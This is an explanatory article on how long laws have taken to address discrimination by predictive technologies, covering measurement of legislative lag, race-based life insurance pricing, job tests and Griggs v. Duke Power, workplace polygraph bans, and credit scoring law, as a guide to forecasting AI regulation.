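# How long laws have taken to catch up with discriminatory uses of predictive technology, and what that implies for AI

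## What legislative lag is and how it is measured

Legislative lag is the time between a problem and the law that deals with it. The term comes up most often in connection with new technology, and predictive technologies have produced a long series of cases. These technologies turn data about a person into a forecast or score, which someone then uses to decide how to treat that person. Examples include credit scores, genetic tests used by insurers, and software that ranks job applicants. Companies have used such methods to refuse people work, credit, insurance or housing, and laws against the practice have usually come years later. The lag is on record for the older technologies, but much of it still has to be forecast for artificial intelligence (AI).

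Suppose a newspaper shows that a hiring program used by several large employers gives lower marks to applicants over fifty, and a forecaster wants to know when a law against this will apply. The answer depends on whether an older law already covers the program, whether one state's law is enough, and whether "apply" means that legislators have passed the law, that it has taken effect, or that somebody has enforced it.

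### The laws that may already apply

The program in the example is an automated decision system, meaning software that makes or heavily influences decisions about people. It could discriminate in two ways. Using an applicant's date of birth to deduct points for age would be disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as age, race or sex. Deducting points for a degree earned long ago, without using the date of birth, would be a neutral rule that falls hardest on older people. A neutral rule has a disparate impact if it burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Predictive technologies are prone to disparate impact because other data often stand in for the protected characteristic.

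A general law applies whatever technology the employer uses. A ban on age discrimination in hiring, for example, covers a program as well as a human recruiter, so where such a ban exists, a forecaster may conclude that the law already applies to the program. A technology-specific law covers one technology or one kind of data, such as genetic test results. Legislators tend to consider one when the general law leaves a gap, for instance because it forbids disparate treatment but not disparate impact, or because applicants cannot find out that a program scored them.

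A law's remaining gap is the people, uses or harms that it does not cover after it takes effect. A lag means little without knowing the remaining gap, because a statute that arrives within two years may still exempt most employers.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Legislative lag can be measured from the technology's first use, the first documented harm, or the first bill. First use is the earliest and often the hardest to date, since companies seldom announce that they have begun to score people. Counting from first use may also include years in which there was nothing to legislate about. Documented harm is the first discriminatory use that a study, court case, official inquiry or news investigation records. Anyone can look up that date, but it depends on somebody having looked for the harm. If discrimination goes unnoticed for fifteen years, counting from the first exposé leaves out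 those years and makes the legislature seem quick. Counting from the first bill measures how long legislators took after one of them introduced it, but leaves out any delay before then.

The end points vary just as much. In the United States, a single state often legislates first, and its law protects only people within its reach. A national law covers more people but may override stronger state laws on the same subject (preemption). Laws commonly take effect some time after enactment. First enforcement may come later still, and may depend on whether the statute contains a private right of action, which lets affected individuals sue instead of waiting for a public authority to act.

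An invented case shows how much these choices matter. A company starts selling landlords a tenant-screening score in 2000. In 2008 a university study finds that the score screens out applicants from one ethnic group more often than other applicants with the same payment record. A legislator introduces a bill in 2009, and one state passes a law in 2010. Congress passes a national law in 2016, which takes effect in 2018, and a regulator brings the first case under it in 2020.

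| Years counted from | First state law (2010) | National law (2016) | National law in force (2018) | First enforcement (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use (2000) | 10 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Documented harm (2008) | 2 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| First bill (2009) | 1 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

An official who wants to show that government responds promptly can say that it took two years, a historian of the national statute would say eight, and a tenants' group could fairly say twenty, all using correct dates. For forecasting when a law will apply, the most useful figure is the time from documented harm to entry into force, which here is ten years for a tenant outside the one state that moved early. Comparing cases requires all the dates for each one. Otherwise, readers might compare a two-year lag for one technology with a twenty-year lag for another and attribute the difference to the legislatures rather than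 to the choice of dates.

With comparable dates, the forecaster can calculate a base rate, which is how often or how fast something has happened in similar past cases. If seven of ten earlier technologies had a national law within fifteen years of the first documented harm, the base rate is 70 percent, and the forecaster starts there before adjusting for how AI differs. The past cases used for comparison are called the reference class. Choosing them takes judgement, and careful people can disagree. Credit scores and genetic tests resemble a hiring program more closely than railways do, but a class limited to close matches may be too small to support a base rate.

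Some cases have no end date. If a newspaper exposed a harm in 2019 and no law had addressed it by December 2026, the lag is at least seven years. Statisticians call this a censored case, and leaving such cases out biases the result. If three technologies got their laws after 5, 8 and 11 years, and a fourth has waited 25 years without one, the finished cases average 8 years. Including the fourth raises the average to at least 12, and that minimum rises every year that no law passes. One remedy is an enactment rate, the number of laws passed divided by the total years during which the bills were pending, which also counts the years when bills failed to pass.

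### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn published the classic account of lag in 1922. He divided culture into material things, such as machines and factories, and the customs, laws and institutions by which people adjust to them. The material things tend to change first, and Ogburn called the period of maladjustment before the rest catches up a cultural lag.

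Ogburn also tried to measure such a lag, using compensation for industrial accidents in the United States as his test case. Under the old law of negligence, an injured worker had to sue and show that the employer was at fault, which suited small workshops with simple tools well enough. As industry grew, the courts allowed employers strong defences: the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been partly careless, or had been hurt through the fault of a fellow worker. Workmen's compensation laws, which paid injured workers according to the injury, replaced this system.

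Ogburn dated the end of the lag to about 1915, because no state had a compensation law in force before 1910 and all but six of the 48 had one by the end of 1921. The start was harder to date because nobody had counted early accidents. Ogburn therefore took a death rate from 1913, roughly one per thousand men in industrial work, and applied it to the 3.5 million men in such work in 1870. That gave 3,500 deaths, along with some 100,000 injuries that disabled men for four weeks or longer. Ogburn concluded from these estimates, and from figures on coal, iron, railways and the growth of towns, that the country had needed compensation laws since some time between 1850 and 1870, which makes the lag about half a century.

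Ogburn's own material would support other figures. Alabama weakened the fellow-worker defence in 1885, and counting to that first statutory remedy gives a lag of 15 to 35 years. Maryland passed a limited compensation law in 1902 that was held unconstitutional, so even "first state law" needs a rule about laws that are struck down. Germany and Austria had legislated in the 1880s. Workers could also sue under general law throughout the period, so Ogburn measured how long a gap in existing law lasted. In one New York study of 902 accidents, 44 percent of the injured received nothing, not even their medical expenses.

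The starting date is the larger difficulty because it depends on a judgement about when the country *ought* to have had such laws. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, the concept of cultural lag was popular from the 1920s through the 1950s despite sound criticism of its subjectivity. Starting from a documented harm removes much of this subjectivity, but someone still has to decide which report counts as the first.

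Ogburn described the delay more than he explained it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, offered an explanation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that avoiding a technology's bad effects requires both knowing about them and being able to change the technology, and that the two are seldom possible at the same time. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) presents this as a dilemma, using the car as an example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Decades later everyone could see the pollution, but so much else depended on cars that changing them was slow and expensive. The tenant score followed the same course on a small scale. There was no evidence against it in 2000, and by 2008 landlords had built their procedures around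 it.

On this account, waiting for evidence causes some lag, and a legislature that never lagged would often be legislating without evidence. Croy thinks the dilemma is too stark, because with most technologies we are neither completely ignorant of the consequences nor certain to learn of them too late. The consequences of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to foresee than those of a car in 1908. This objection is strong for predictive technologies because they resemble one another. A legislator who has seen what written job tests did to some applicants has a fair idea of what a hiring program might do, and could in principle act before the first documented harm, which would make the lag negative. Ogburn also allowed for a negative lag, but thought it would take an unusual degree of planning and prediction.

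Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, is closely associated with the term "pacing problem", the current name for the subject. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects work on it by lawyers, ethicists and engineers. In his own chapter, Marchant claims that technology is speeding up, with exponential growth in computing power and DNA sequencing among his examples. He separately claims that legislatures, agencies and courts have been slowing down. One of his illustrations is an American clean-air statute in which Congress tied requirements to a particular ozone standard while also ordering the environmental agency to revise the standard periodically, so the requirements were bound to become outdated.

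The second claim matters more to a forecaster. A faster technology does more harm during a lag of a given length, but slower institutions make the lag longer. If institutions have slowed, forecasts for the 2020s based on dates from the 1970s would be too optimistic.

In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant argues that waiting for legislation is irresponsible and recommends "soft law", meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that no court can directly enforce. There is good reason not to count soft law as the end of a lag, although counting it would reduce many lags to almost nothing. Soft law gives a rejected job applicant little recourse, and when Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled 634 soft-law programmes for AI, they found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered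 what they promised.

The same essay includes a censored case, one where the lag had not yet ended. In 2021 the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology, fifteen years after Marchant took part in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern it. The lag is at least fifteen years, but it is counted from a debate among experts, so it should not be grouped with lags counted from a documented harm.

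### Which problems need a new law

All of this assumes that a new technology needs a new law, and often it does not. Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, has sorted the legal problems that technological change does cause. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, distinguishes four:

- There may be a need for special rules, to ban, restrict or encourage something that was not possible before.
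- It may be uncertain how existing law applies. Genetic testing raised the question whether a doctor must warn a patient's relatives about an inherited disease.
- Existing rules may cover too much or too little, because their drafters did not have the technology in mind. Various groups worried that privacy and anti-discrimination laws failed to protect people at risk of genetic disease.
- A rule may rest on a premise that no longer holds. English and American property law treated a right to cross someone's land as personal unless its holder owned land nearby, which made little sense once the holder was a railway company.

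Sorting the problems matters for measurement because they end in different ways. A court can settle an uncertainty without any statute. In 2001 a Massachusetts court had little trouble deciding whether a name typed at the end of an email was a signature, because earlier cases had accepted typed names on telegrams. *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (Bennett Moses, 2007), which gives this example, argues that older law usually applies to new circumstances without confusion and that the image of law losing a race overstates the trouble. Some critics go further and reject the idea of lag altogether. Someone compiling lags who found no American statute on signing emails might record a long censored case, even though no problem remained for a statute to fix.

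The rules that apply to discrimination by predictive technology are mostly too narrow. Courts can extend an old prohibition somewhat, for example by holding that a ban on race discrimination covers a score that merely tracks race, if the wording allows it. But they cannot easily add a new protected characteristic, such as a genetic predisposition, to a list that a legislature wrote. For harms that require such an addition, the date of the statute is a meaningful measure of when the law caught up.

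### Branwen's notes of 2013

In June 2013 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made notes on how quickly Western legislatures respond to new technical developments, an early attempt from outside academia to collect lags as evidence about AI. Branwen found little research, most of it about industries that were already heavily regulated. For example, a 1979 study found that car insurance prices took 21 months to change in regulated American states and 11 months elsewhere, but these figures concern price approvals and don't measure how long a legislature takes to act.

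Branwen distinguishes regulatory *lag*, the time between a technology becoming feasible and the arrival of rules that restrain it, from regulatory *delay*, the time a working technology remains illegal before the law permits it. Branwen expected lag for software, including AI, because it was mostly unregulated.

Computer hacking had the longest lag of the three main cases. People discovered in the mid-1960s how to manipulate the telephone network to make free calls, and by 1971 they were selling devices for it. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, and serious enforcement is usually dated to a Secret Service operation in 1990. The national law came about two decades after the first use, and serious enforcement a few years later.

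High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, became possible around 1998 and grew quickly after 2005. Congress had passed no law on it when Branwen wrote, so this was a censored case of fifteen years. But regulators did respond after share prices briefly collapsed in the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. On June 10, the Securities and Exchange Commission published new rules for halting trading. This first response came twelve years after high-frequency trading became feasible, but five weeks after the visible harm. The agency could respond to the crash that quickly because it already had the power to act without Congress. The rules were a pilot that covered only certain stocks and derivatives, so they left a wide gap in regulation.

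Self-driving cars are the third case. In 2005, several vehicles completed a desert course set by the US Defense Department, and Nevada passed the first state law six years later, in 2011. But Nevada acted at Google's urging, and its law required the motor vehicle department to write rules under which companies could test the cars. In Branwen's own terms, this looks more like the end of a delay than of a lag. It may have been neither, since the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith concluded in 2012 that automated driving was probably already legal in the United States.

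Branwen concluded that political response is slow, "on the order of political cycles". An AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI would rise from modest to overwhelming ability. Branwen thought that even a takeoff lasting five years or more could happen without any meaningful political control, and so would in effect be a fast one.

The warning is reasonable, but the cases support it only loosely. Two of the three lags are much longer than a political cycle, and the shortest is for a law that the affected industry wanted. Branwen states no rule for choosing the cases, and none of them concerns discrimination.

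The length of a legislative lag depends on the event chosen as its start. One reader of the notes proposed aviation as an example, counting 23 years from the Wright brothers' flight in 1903 to the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, and 17 years to Britain's rules of 1920. Counting from around 1910, when crashes at flying exhibitions became frequent, shortens the American lag by about seven years. Another reader, discussing drones, wanted to count from when an ordinary buyer could first have turned one into a weapon, whether or not anybody had done so.

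## Insurance tables, job tests and lie detectors, 1881 to 1988

Mortality tables, job tests and lie detectors are all predictive technologies, though lists of new technologies seldom include them. Their legal histories are long enough to show what happened after a law passed.

### Life insurance priced by race

In the 1870s American companies began selling industrial insurance, small policies that paid for a last illness and a burial. Agents collected premiums of a few cents a week door to door. Prudential and Metropolitan Life, two of the largest sellers, at first offered Black and white customers the same terms, as Heen recounts in *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* (2009).

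Prudential announced in a circular of March 10, 1881 that Black adults would get a third less insurance for the same premium, and that the premium for a Black child would rise to five cents a week. The company gave "excessive mortality" as its reason. A Black customer aged thirty who paid ten cents a week got $104 of cover, compared with about $156 for a white customer. Metropolitan had stopped insuring Black customers, but resumed later that year with the same reduction.

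The companies printed this practice in their rate tables, so nobody had to expose it. The first law came three years later, in 1884, when Massachusetts forbade life insurers to charge Black customers more than white ones or to pay them less. An insurer that turned down a Black applicant had to supply, on request, a doctor's certificate that the refusal was based on health and not on colour. Connecticut passed a similar law in 1887, Ohio in 1889, New York in 1891, Michigan in 1893 and Minnesota in 1895. New Jersey had one by 1902. Rhode Island had one by 1894 but repealed it before 1906.

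These laws controlled the price of a policy but could not make a company sell one. After protesting in vain, the insurers stopped seeking Black customers in Massachusetts. When other states passed similar laws, Prudential stopped seeking Black customers anywhere, and Metropolitan told its agents not to solicit them in states with those laws. In 1894 Metropolitan returned to equal premiums and resumed soliciting in those states, but it required every Black applicant to have a full medical examination. After new mortality tables appeared in 1907, it created separate "substandard" plans and paid agents no commission for selling standard policies to Black customers.

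John Hancock, the third large seller, never had two sets of rates, according to its expert witness in a later lawsuit. But until about 1953 it did not solicit Black customers or pay commission on their policies. It sold roughly 70 million industrial policies, about 550,000 of them to Black customers, and about 400,000 of those date from 1954 or later.

Insurers defended these practices as arithmetic. Heen accepts for the sake of argument that death rates differed by race, but points to a larger difference by sex that the companies ignored. In Metropolitan's own figures for 1911 to 1916, the death rate of white men aged 35 to 44 was 72 percent higher than that of white women, while the rate for Black men of that age was only 20 percent higher than for white men. Yet the industrial insurers did not charge men more than women. They treated white men as the standard risk and set other people's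 prices relative to them.

Frederick Hoffman, a German-born statistician, wrote the fullest defence of the practice. Prudential hired him in 1894, when several states had already passed bans. His *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1896) compiles death rates from health reports, army records and the census. In New Orleans in 1890, for example, tuberculosis killed 588 of every 100,000 Black residents and 250 of every 100,000 white ones, and the Black rate was higher in all fourteen cities in the table. The book attributes such gaps to "race traits" and an inherited weakness rather than to living conditions, and predicts that the Black population will gradually die out. In the preface, Hoffman claims that his foreign birth protects him from bias.

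The death rates supported a forecast that Black policyholders would, on average, die sooner, but not the explanation given for it. Hoffman came closest to comparing Black and white people in similar circumstances when he discussed the patients of the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency that had looked after former slaves. But Robert Reyburn, the doctor who reported on those patients, had concluded that tuberculosis was no more destructive to Black people than to white people living in similar conditions, which Hoffman found "difficult to understand".

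Kelly Miller, a mathematician at Howard University, answered the book within a year in *A Review of Hoffman's Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1897). He noted that the same tables gave death rates of 33.4 per thousand for Munich and 32.6 for Black residents of Washington, and asked what racial weakness explained the German deaths. By Hoffman's own account, half of the Black children who died had never received medical attention. The Black death rate in the District of Columbia had also fallen from 40.8 per thousand in 1876 to 29.5 in 1896, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed trait.

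The prediction of extinction fared no better. It relied on the 1890 census, in which the growth of the Black population dropped from 22 percent a decade to 13.5 percent. Miller suspected an undercount, and calculated that the white population, excluding immigrants, had grown even more slowly.

Miller made the better argument, but losing it did not stop the insurers. According to Bouk's *The Requirements of Risk*, their principle that differences in risk require differences in treatment survived the state laws and eventually undermined them. Early in the twentieth century the companies found new scientific justifications and became leading producers of statistics on Black mortality.

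Race-based pricing began to end in 1948, when Metropolitan equalised its benefits after years of pressure from civil rights groups and, later, a trade union. The industry adopted a single mortality table in the early 1960s, but a 1988 survey found 22 insurers still collecting race-based premiums on old policies. In 2000, Insurance Journal reported in *RACIAL DISCRIMINATION ALLEGATIONS* (2000) that Prudential had acknowledged pricing by race in the past and said it had stopped in the 1950s. American General agreed that year to pay $206 million, mostly to Black policyholders. MetLife settled in 2002 and John Hancock in 2009.

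The lawyers in these cases relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1866, a general law that gives all citizens the same right to make contracts. Congress passed it fifteen years before Prudential issued its circular, but the Supreme Court did not apply it to private contracts until the 1970s. Congress never passed a law specifically against pricing life insurance by race.

The Massachusetts ban was still in force in February 2026, with a maximum fine of $100 (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 122*). Its wording covers disparate treatment of people of African descent but does not mention disparate impact. *Racial Discrimination in Life Insurance*, a modern comparison of states, finds that strong bans make no difference to how likely Black people are to buy life insurance relative to white people. That result does not show whether the laws affect price.

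### Job tests and Griggs v. Duke Power

Employers began using psychological tests in the 1910s, and the practice grew after the US Army tested some 1.7 million recruits during the First World War. In 1964, a hearing examiner in Illinois ruled that a test used by the electronics company Motorola discriminated by race, an early official finding of this kind. A Black applicant with experience repairing televisions had failed the test, a short measure of general ability. The Illinois Supreme Court later set the finding aside.

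The ruling alarmed employers while the US Senate was debating the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII of the act forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Senator John Tower secured an amendment that allowed "professionally developed" ability tests, as long as employers did not design, intend or use them to discriminate. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* recounts that Congress also created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to administer Title VII, but removed the enforcement powers that the bill had originally given it.

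Employers who could no longer openly reject Black applicants now had permission to screen them with tests. In 1970 the EEOC reported a marked increase in testing, including doubtful tests that tended to discriminate. Some employers may just have wanted a more objective way to hire. Whatever their motive, the effect on applicants depended on whether the tests predicted job performance.

Before 1965, Duke Power's steam plant at Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in its labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job elsewhere in the plant. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new workers in the other departments to pass two commercial aptitude tests as well as have a high-school diploma. Workers already in the labour department could transfer if they had a diploma or, from September, passed the tests. The pass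 marks were roughly the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

Willie Griggs and twelve other Black workers sued. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate and let the requirements stand. In March 1971 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that part of the decision, holding that a requirement that keeps out Black workers and has no demonstrated relation to the job is illegal even if the employer's intent was good. The Court cited census figures showing that 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12 percent of Black men. In another case, 58 percent of white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. The company had never studied whether the tests predicted good work, and white employees hired without meeting the requirements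 were performing well.

Title VII made this reading possible because it forbids classifying workers in ways that "tend to deprive" them of opportunities, a phrase about effects. The Court also deferred to EEOC guidelines of 1966, which interpreted Tower's amendment as protecting only tests related to the job. Critics reply that Congress had meant to outlaw intentional discrimination, and that the amendment was supposed to keep tests like these lawful. The objection has some force as history, but Congress itself later adopted the Court's approach. A disparate impact case now proceeds in three steps:

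1. The worker identifies a particular practice, such as a test, and shows with statistics that it excludes a protected group disproportionately.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, for instance with a study comparing test scores with later performance.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer as well with less effect on the group, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

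The first step depends on how large a difference must be to count. In 1978 four federal agencies set out a rule of thumb in their joint guidelines on employee selection. They would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was less than four-fifths of the highest rate for any group.

Suppose 120 white and 80 Black applicants take a test, and the employer hires 60 of the white applicants and 24 of the Black ones. The selection rates are 50 percent for white applicants and 30 percent for Black applicants. Dividing 30 by 50 gives 0.6, which is below 0.8, so the test fails the rule. The employer would have had to hire 32 Black applicants, or 40 percent, to meet the rule. The pass rates that the Supreme Court cited give a ratio of 6/58, or about 0.1.

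The rule is easy to apply but crude. If an employer hires 5 of 10 white applicants and 1 of 5 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.4, but one more Black hire would raise it to 0.8, enough to meet the rule. An employer that hires 6,000 of 10,000 white applicants and 5,000 of 10,000 Black applicants also meets the rule, with a ratio of 0.83, although a gap that large among so many applicants is almost certainly not due to chance. The guidelines therefore let agencies consider statistical significance too. Failing the rule does not make a test illegal, because the employer can still defend it at the second step.

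For two decades the protection depended on the Court's interpretation. The Court weakened it in 1989 by making the employer's defence easier. Congress restored it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII. Current suits over AI hiring tools rely on the same principle.

A considerable gap remains. Title VII exempts employers with fewer than fifteen workers and does not protect independent contractors. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* points out that ride-hailing platforms can therefore drop drivers over passengers' possibly prejudiced ratings without liability under Title VII. Rejected applicants also rarely know how others scored. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, which left more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs.

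### Lie detectors at work

A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers deception from stronger reactions to the questions that matter, such as whether the person has stolen from an employer. American police began using the device in the 1920s, and by the early 1930s one of its developers, Leonarde Keeler, was testing bank employees in Chicago. By the mid-1980s private employers were giving roughly two million tests a year, mostly to job applicants.

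In 1959, Massachusetts became the first state to ban employers from requiring lie detector tests. A U.S. House committee that had examined federal agencies' use of the tests concluded in 1965 that no machine or person could reliably detect lies. Senator Sam Ervin introduced a bill in 1971 that would have covered private employers as well as federal agencies, and a Senate subcommittee under Ervin published a critical study in 1974. Senator Birch Bayh introduced another bill in 1977, but neither passed. Retailers, banks and drug distributors argued that they needed the tests to prevent theft, and other opponents wanted to leave the matter to the states.

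The best evidence on accuracy came from *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*, a 1983 review by the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional research agency. It examined ten studies of real criminal investigations that used the most common technique. On average, examiners correctly classified 86 percent of the guilty and wrongly classified 19 percent of the innocent as deceptive. The share of innocent people misclassified ranged from zero to 75 percent across the studies. The agency found some support for using polygraphs to investigate specific crimes, but very little for using them to screen applicants or whole workforces.

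Screening is harder because most of the people tested have done nothing wrong. Suppose an employer tests 1,000 workers, of whom 50 are thieves. At the average rates in the review, the test flags 43 of the thieves and 181 honest workers, so about four in five of the workers flagged are innocent. Real screening could well be less accurate, since the rates come from investigations of known crimes, while job applicants are asked vaguer questions about their whole working lives.

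The House passed a ban in 1986, but the Senate did not vote on it. Both chambers passed a new version in the next Congress. By then, about twenty states had their own restrictions. President Reagan signed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act on June 27, 1988, and it took effect six months later. It stops most private employers from requiring, requesting or using lie detector tests, and it lets workers sue employers who violate it. Stricter state laws still apply.

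The exemptions cover the interests that had opposed a ban. Federal, state and local governments may still test their own employees, and the federal government may test certain defence and intelligence contractors. Security firms may test applicants for some guard jobs, and drug companies may test people who would have access to controlled substances. Any private employer investigating a specific theft or similar loss may ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access to the property and the employer can state in writing why it reasonably suspects them. The employee may refuse, and the employer may not dismiss them for a failed test alone.

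The definition of a lie detector leaves another gap. It covers only mechanical and electrical devices, so employers could switch to written honesty tests, which ask applicants about their attitudes to theft and their past conduct. The Massachusetts ban on lie detectors also covers written examinations, and an applicant has since invoked it against software that analysed video interviews.

### Speed and effect

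| | Life insurance priced by race | Job tests | Lie detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 1881 | 1910s | Early 1930s |
| Documented harm | 1881 | 1964 | 1965 |
| First bill | By 1884 (state) | 1940s (general law) | By 1959 (state), by 1971 (federal) |
| First state law | 1884 | 1945 (general law, New York) | 1959 |
| First national law | 1866 (general law) | 1964 (general law) | 1988 |
| In force | 1884 (state), 1970s for private contracts (federal) | 1965, extended to test effects in 1971 | December 1988 |
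| First major enforcement | Settlements from 2000 | 1971 | After December 1988 |
| Main remaining gap | Refusal to solicit, neutral rules | Small employers, contractors | Governments, written tests |

Massachusetts acted against race-based insurance within three years, but no large insurer abandoned it until 64 years after that. Job tests came under an existing general law seven years after the Illinois finding. The national polygraph ban came 23 years after the House committee's report, but it ended most of the testing it targeted.

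The difference is partly due to what the affected people could see. Someone wired to a polygraph knows they are being tested and can complain the same day. A worker who fails a written test knows the result, but needs other people's scores to show that the test discriminates. A Black family that no insurance agent visited had no refusal to challenge, and the doctor's certificate that Massachusetts required did not help people who had never been invited to apply.

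## Credit reports and credit scores, 1956 to 2026

A person who was denied a loan in the United States in 1960 usually could not find out why. The lender had probably bought a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of how people pay their debts, and the bureau's contract typically forbade the lender to show the report to the applicant. A few lenders were also starting to use credit scores, which turn facts about an applicant into a number that predicts repayment. Credit reports and credit scores have separate histories, and Congress passed laws on reports first.

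### How a scorecard works

William Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, founded Fair, Isaac and Company in California in 1956. In 1958 they wrote to fifty large lenders, offering to explain how statistics could improve lending decisions. By the company's account, only one replied. Fair, Isaac sold its first scoring system that year to a finance company called American Investments.

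To build such a system, a statistician starts with the lender's old accounts, sorted into "good" ones that customers repaid and "bad" ones that they did not. If a lender has 900 good accounts and 100 bad ones, the odds of repayment are 9 to 1. The statistician then compares how common each answer on the application form was in the two groups.

| Answer on the form | Share of good accounts | Share of bad accounts | Ratio | Points |
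|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns home | 60% | 30% | 2.00 | +20 |
| Rents | 40% | 70% | 0.57 | −16 |
| Two years or more in job | 80% | 40% | 2.00 | +20 |
| Less than two years in job | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | −32 |
| Has a bank account | 90% | 60% | 1.50 | +12 |
| Has no bank account | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | −40 |

The points are 20 times the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment. Everyone starts with 100 points, which represents the average odds of 9 to 1. An applicant who rents, has held the same job for five years and has a bank account scores 100 − 16 + 20 + 12 = 116. Multiplying the average odds by the three ratios gives about 15 to 1, or a 6 percent chance of default. Another renter with a bank account, who started their job six months ago, scores 64, or odds of 2.6 to 1 and a 28 percent chance of default. If the lender earns $100 on a good loan and loses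 $600 on a bad one, it breaks even at odds of 6 to 1, or 88 points, so it would accept the first applicant and refuse the second.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the answers are unrelated, but homeowners tend to stay longer in their jobs, so the example counts some information twice. Real scorecards correct for this with regression or similar methods.

The table does not include race. But the Black homeownership rate was 30 percentage points below the white rate in 2022, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, an announcement by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). Owning a home rather than renting adds 36 points in the example, so that gap would put the average Black applicant about 11 points behind the average white applicant, even if their other answers were the same.

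### Secret files and the Fair Credit Reporting Act

Credit reports were much older than scores. Retail Credit, the Atlanta company now called Equifax, dates from 1899. Its investigators also prepared reports for insurers and employers, and asked neighbours about a person's drinking, housekeeping and marriage. In March 1968 a House subcommittee under Representative Cornelius Gallagher held hearings on credit bureaus. The complaints were about gossip, outdated information and files that mixed up people with similar names, none of which the people affected could see or correct.

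Senator William Proxmire introduced a bill in January 1969, and a few states, including New Mexico, passed their own laws that year. The Fair Credit Reporting Act became law in October 1970 and took effect in April 1971, about three years after the House hearings.

The act let people learn the "nature and substance" of what a bureau held on them, apart from medical information, but did not entitle them to a copy. If someone disputed an item, the bureau had to investigate and delete anything it could not verify. Bureaus had to remove most unfavourable items after seven years. If a lender, insurer or employer refused someone or charged them more (an "adverse action") even partly because of a credit report, it had to tell the person so and name the bureau, but did not have to give a reason.

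An early case shows how these rights worked together. In 1971 a car insurer moved to cancel the policy of James Millstone, a newspaper editor in St Louis, after a reporting firm described him, based on one neighbour's account, as a "hippie type" suspected of using drugs. Because Millstone learned that the decision was based on a report, he could demand to know its contents, which the firm disclosed only in pieces. In 1974 a federal court awarded him $2,500 in damages and another $25,000 to punish the firm.

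The act did not address discrimination, so a lender with an accurate report could still refuse a woman a loan it would have given a man. It also covered only reports used for purposes such as credit, insurance and employment, and many data brokers later fell outside it as a result.

### Women's credit and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act

The National Commission on Consumer Finance, which Congress had set up to study lending, heard evidence on women's credit in May 1972. Lenders often ignored part or all of a wife's income because they assumed she would have children and stop working. Some asked for a doctor's letter about birth control. When a woman married, stores closed her account and opened a new one in her husband's name, so she had no credit history if they later divorced.

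Representative Bella Abzug introduced bills on the subject the same year, and Washington State passed a ban in 1973. In October 1974 Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which took effect a year later. The original act covered only sex and marital status. In March 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the exercise of rights under consumer credit law, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The additions took effect in March 1977.

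Women had a national law in force less than three and a half years after the hearings, but Black borrowers waited longer. The US Commission on Civil Rights reported discrimination by mortgage lenders in 1961, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 banned it for home loans. No comparable federal statute covered car loans or store cards until the 1976 extension took effect in 1977, sixteen years after the Commission's report. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 already covered contracts, but it prohibits only intentional discrimination.

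The 1976 amendments also required lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, or tell them that they could ask for them. Under the adverse-action rule, lenders already had to name the credit bureau, so applicants knew where to look for a mistake, but not why they had been turned down. Lenders could not simply say that an applicant had failed to reach the qualifying score. In the worked example, the lender would have to tell the second applicant that it had refused the loan because they had been in their job for only a short time.

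### Regulation B and the effects test

The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules under the act, known as Regulation B. The regulation gave scoring a favoured place by allowing lenders to use an applicant's age in a score if the scoring system was statistically sound. Even then, the system could not count age against anyone aged 62 or over. To qualify, it had to meet four conditions:

1. Its data had to come from comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
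2. Its purpose had to be to judge creditworthiness in line with the lender's legitimate business interests, such as limiting bad debts.
3. Its developers had to build and validate it by accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender had to revalidate it periodically and adjust it if its predictions worsened.

These conditions test accuracy, and a system can meet all four while refusing far more Black applicants than white ones. The Board addressed that possibility in a 1977 footnote, stating that Congress had intended an "effects test" for credit, the disparate impact standard the Supreme Court had set for employers in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The regulation's official commentary later warned that the test applied to the factors in credit scoring systems.

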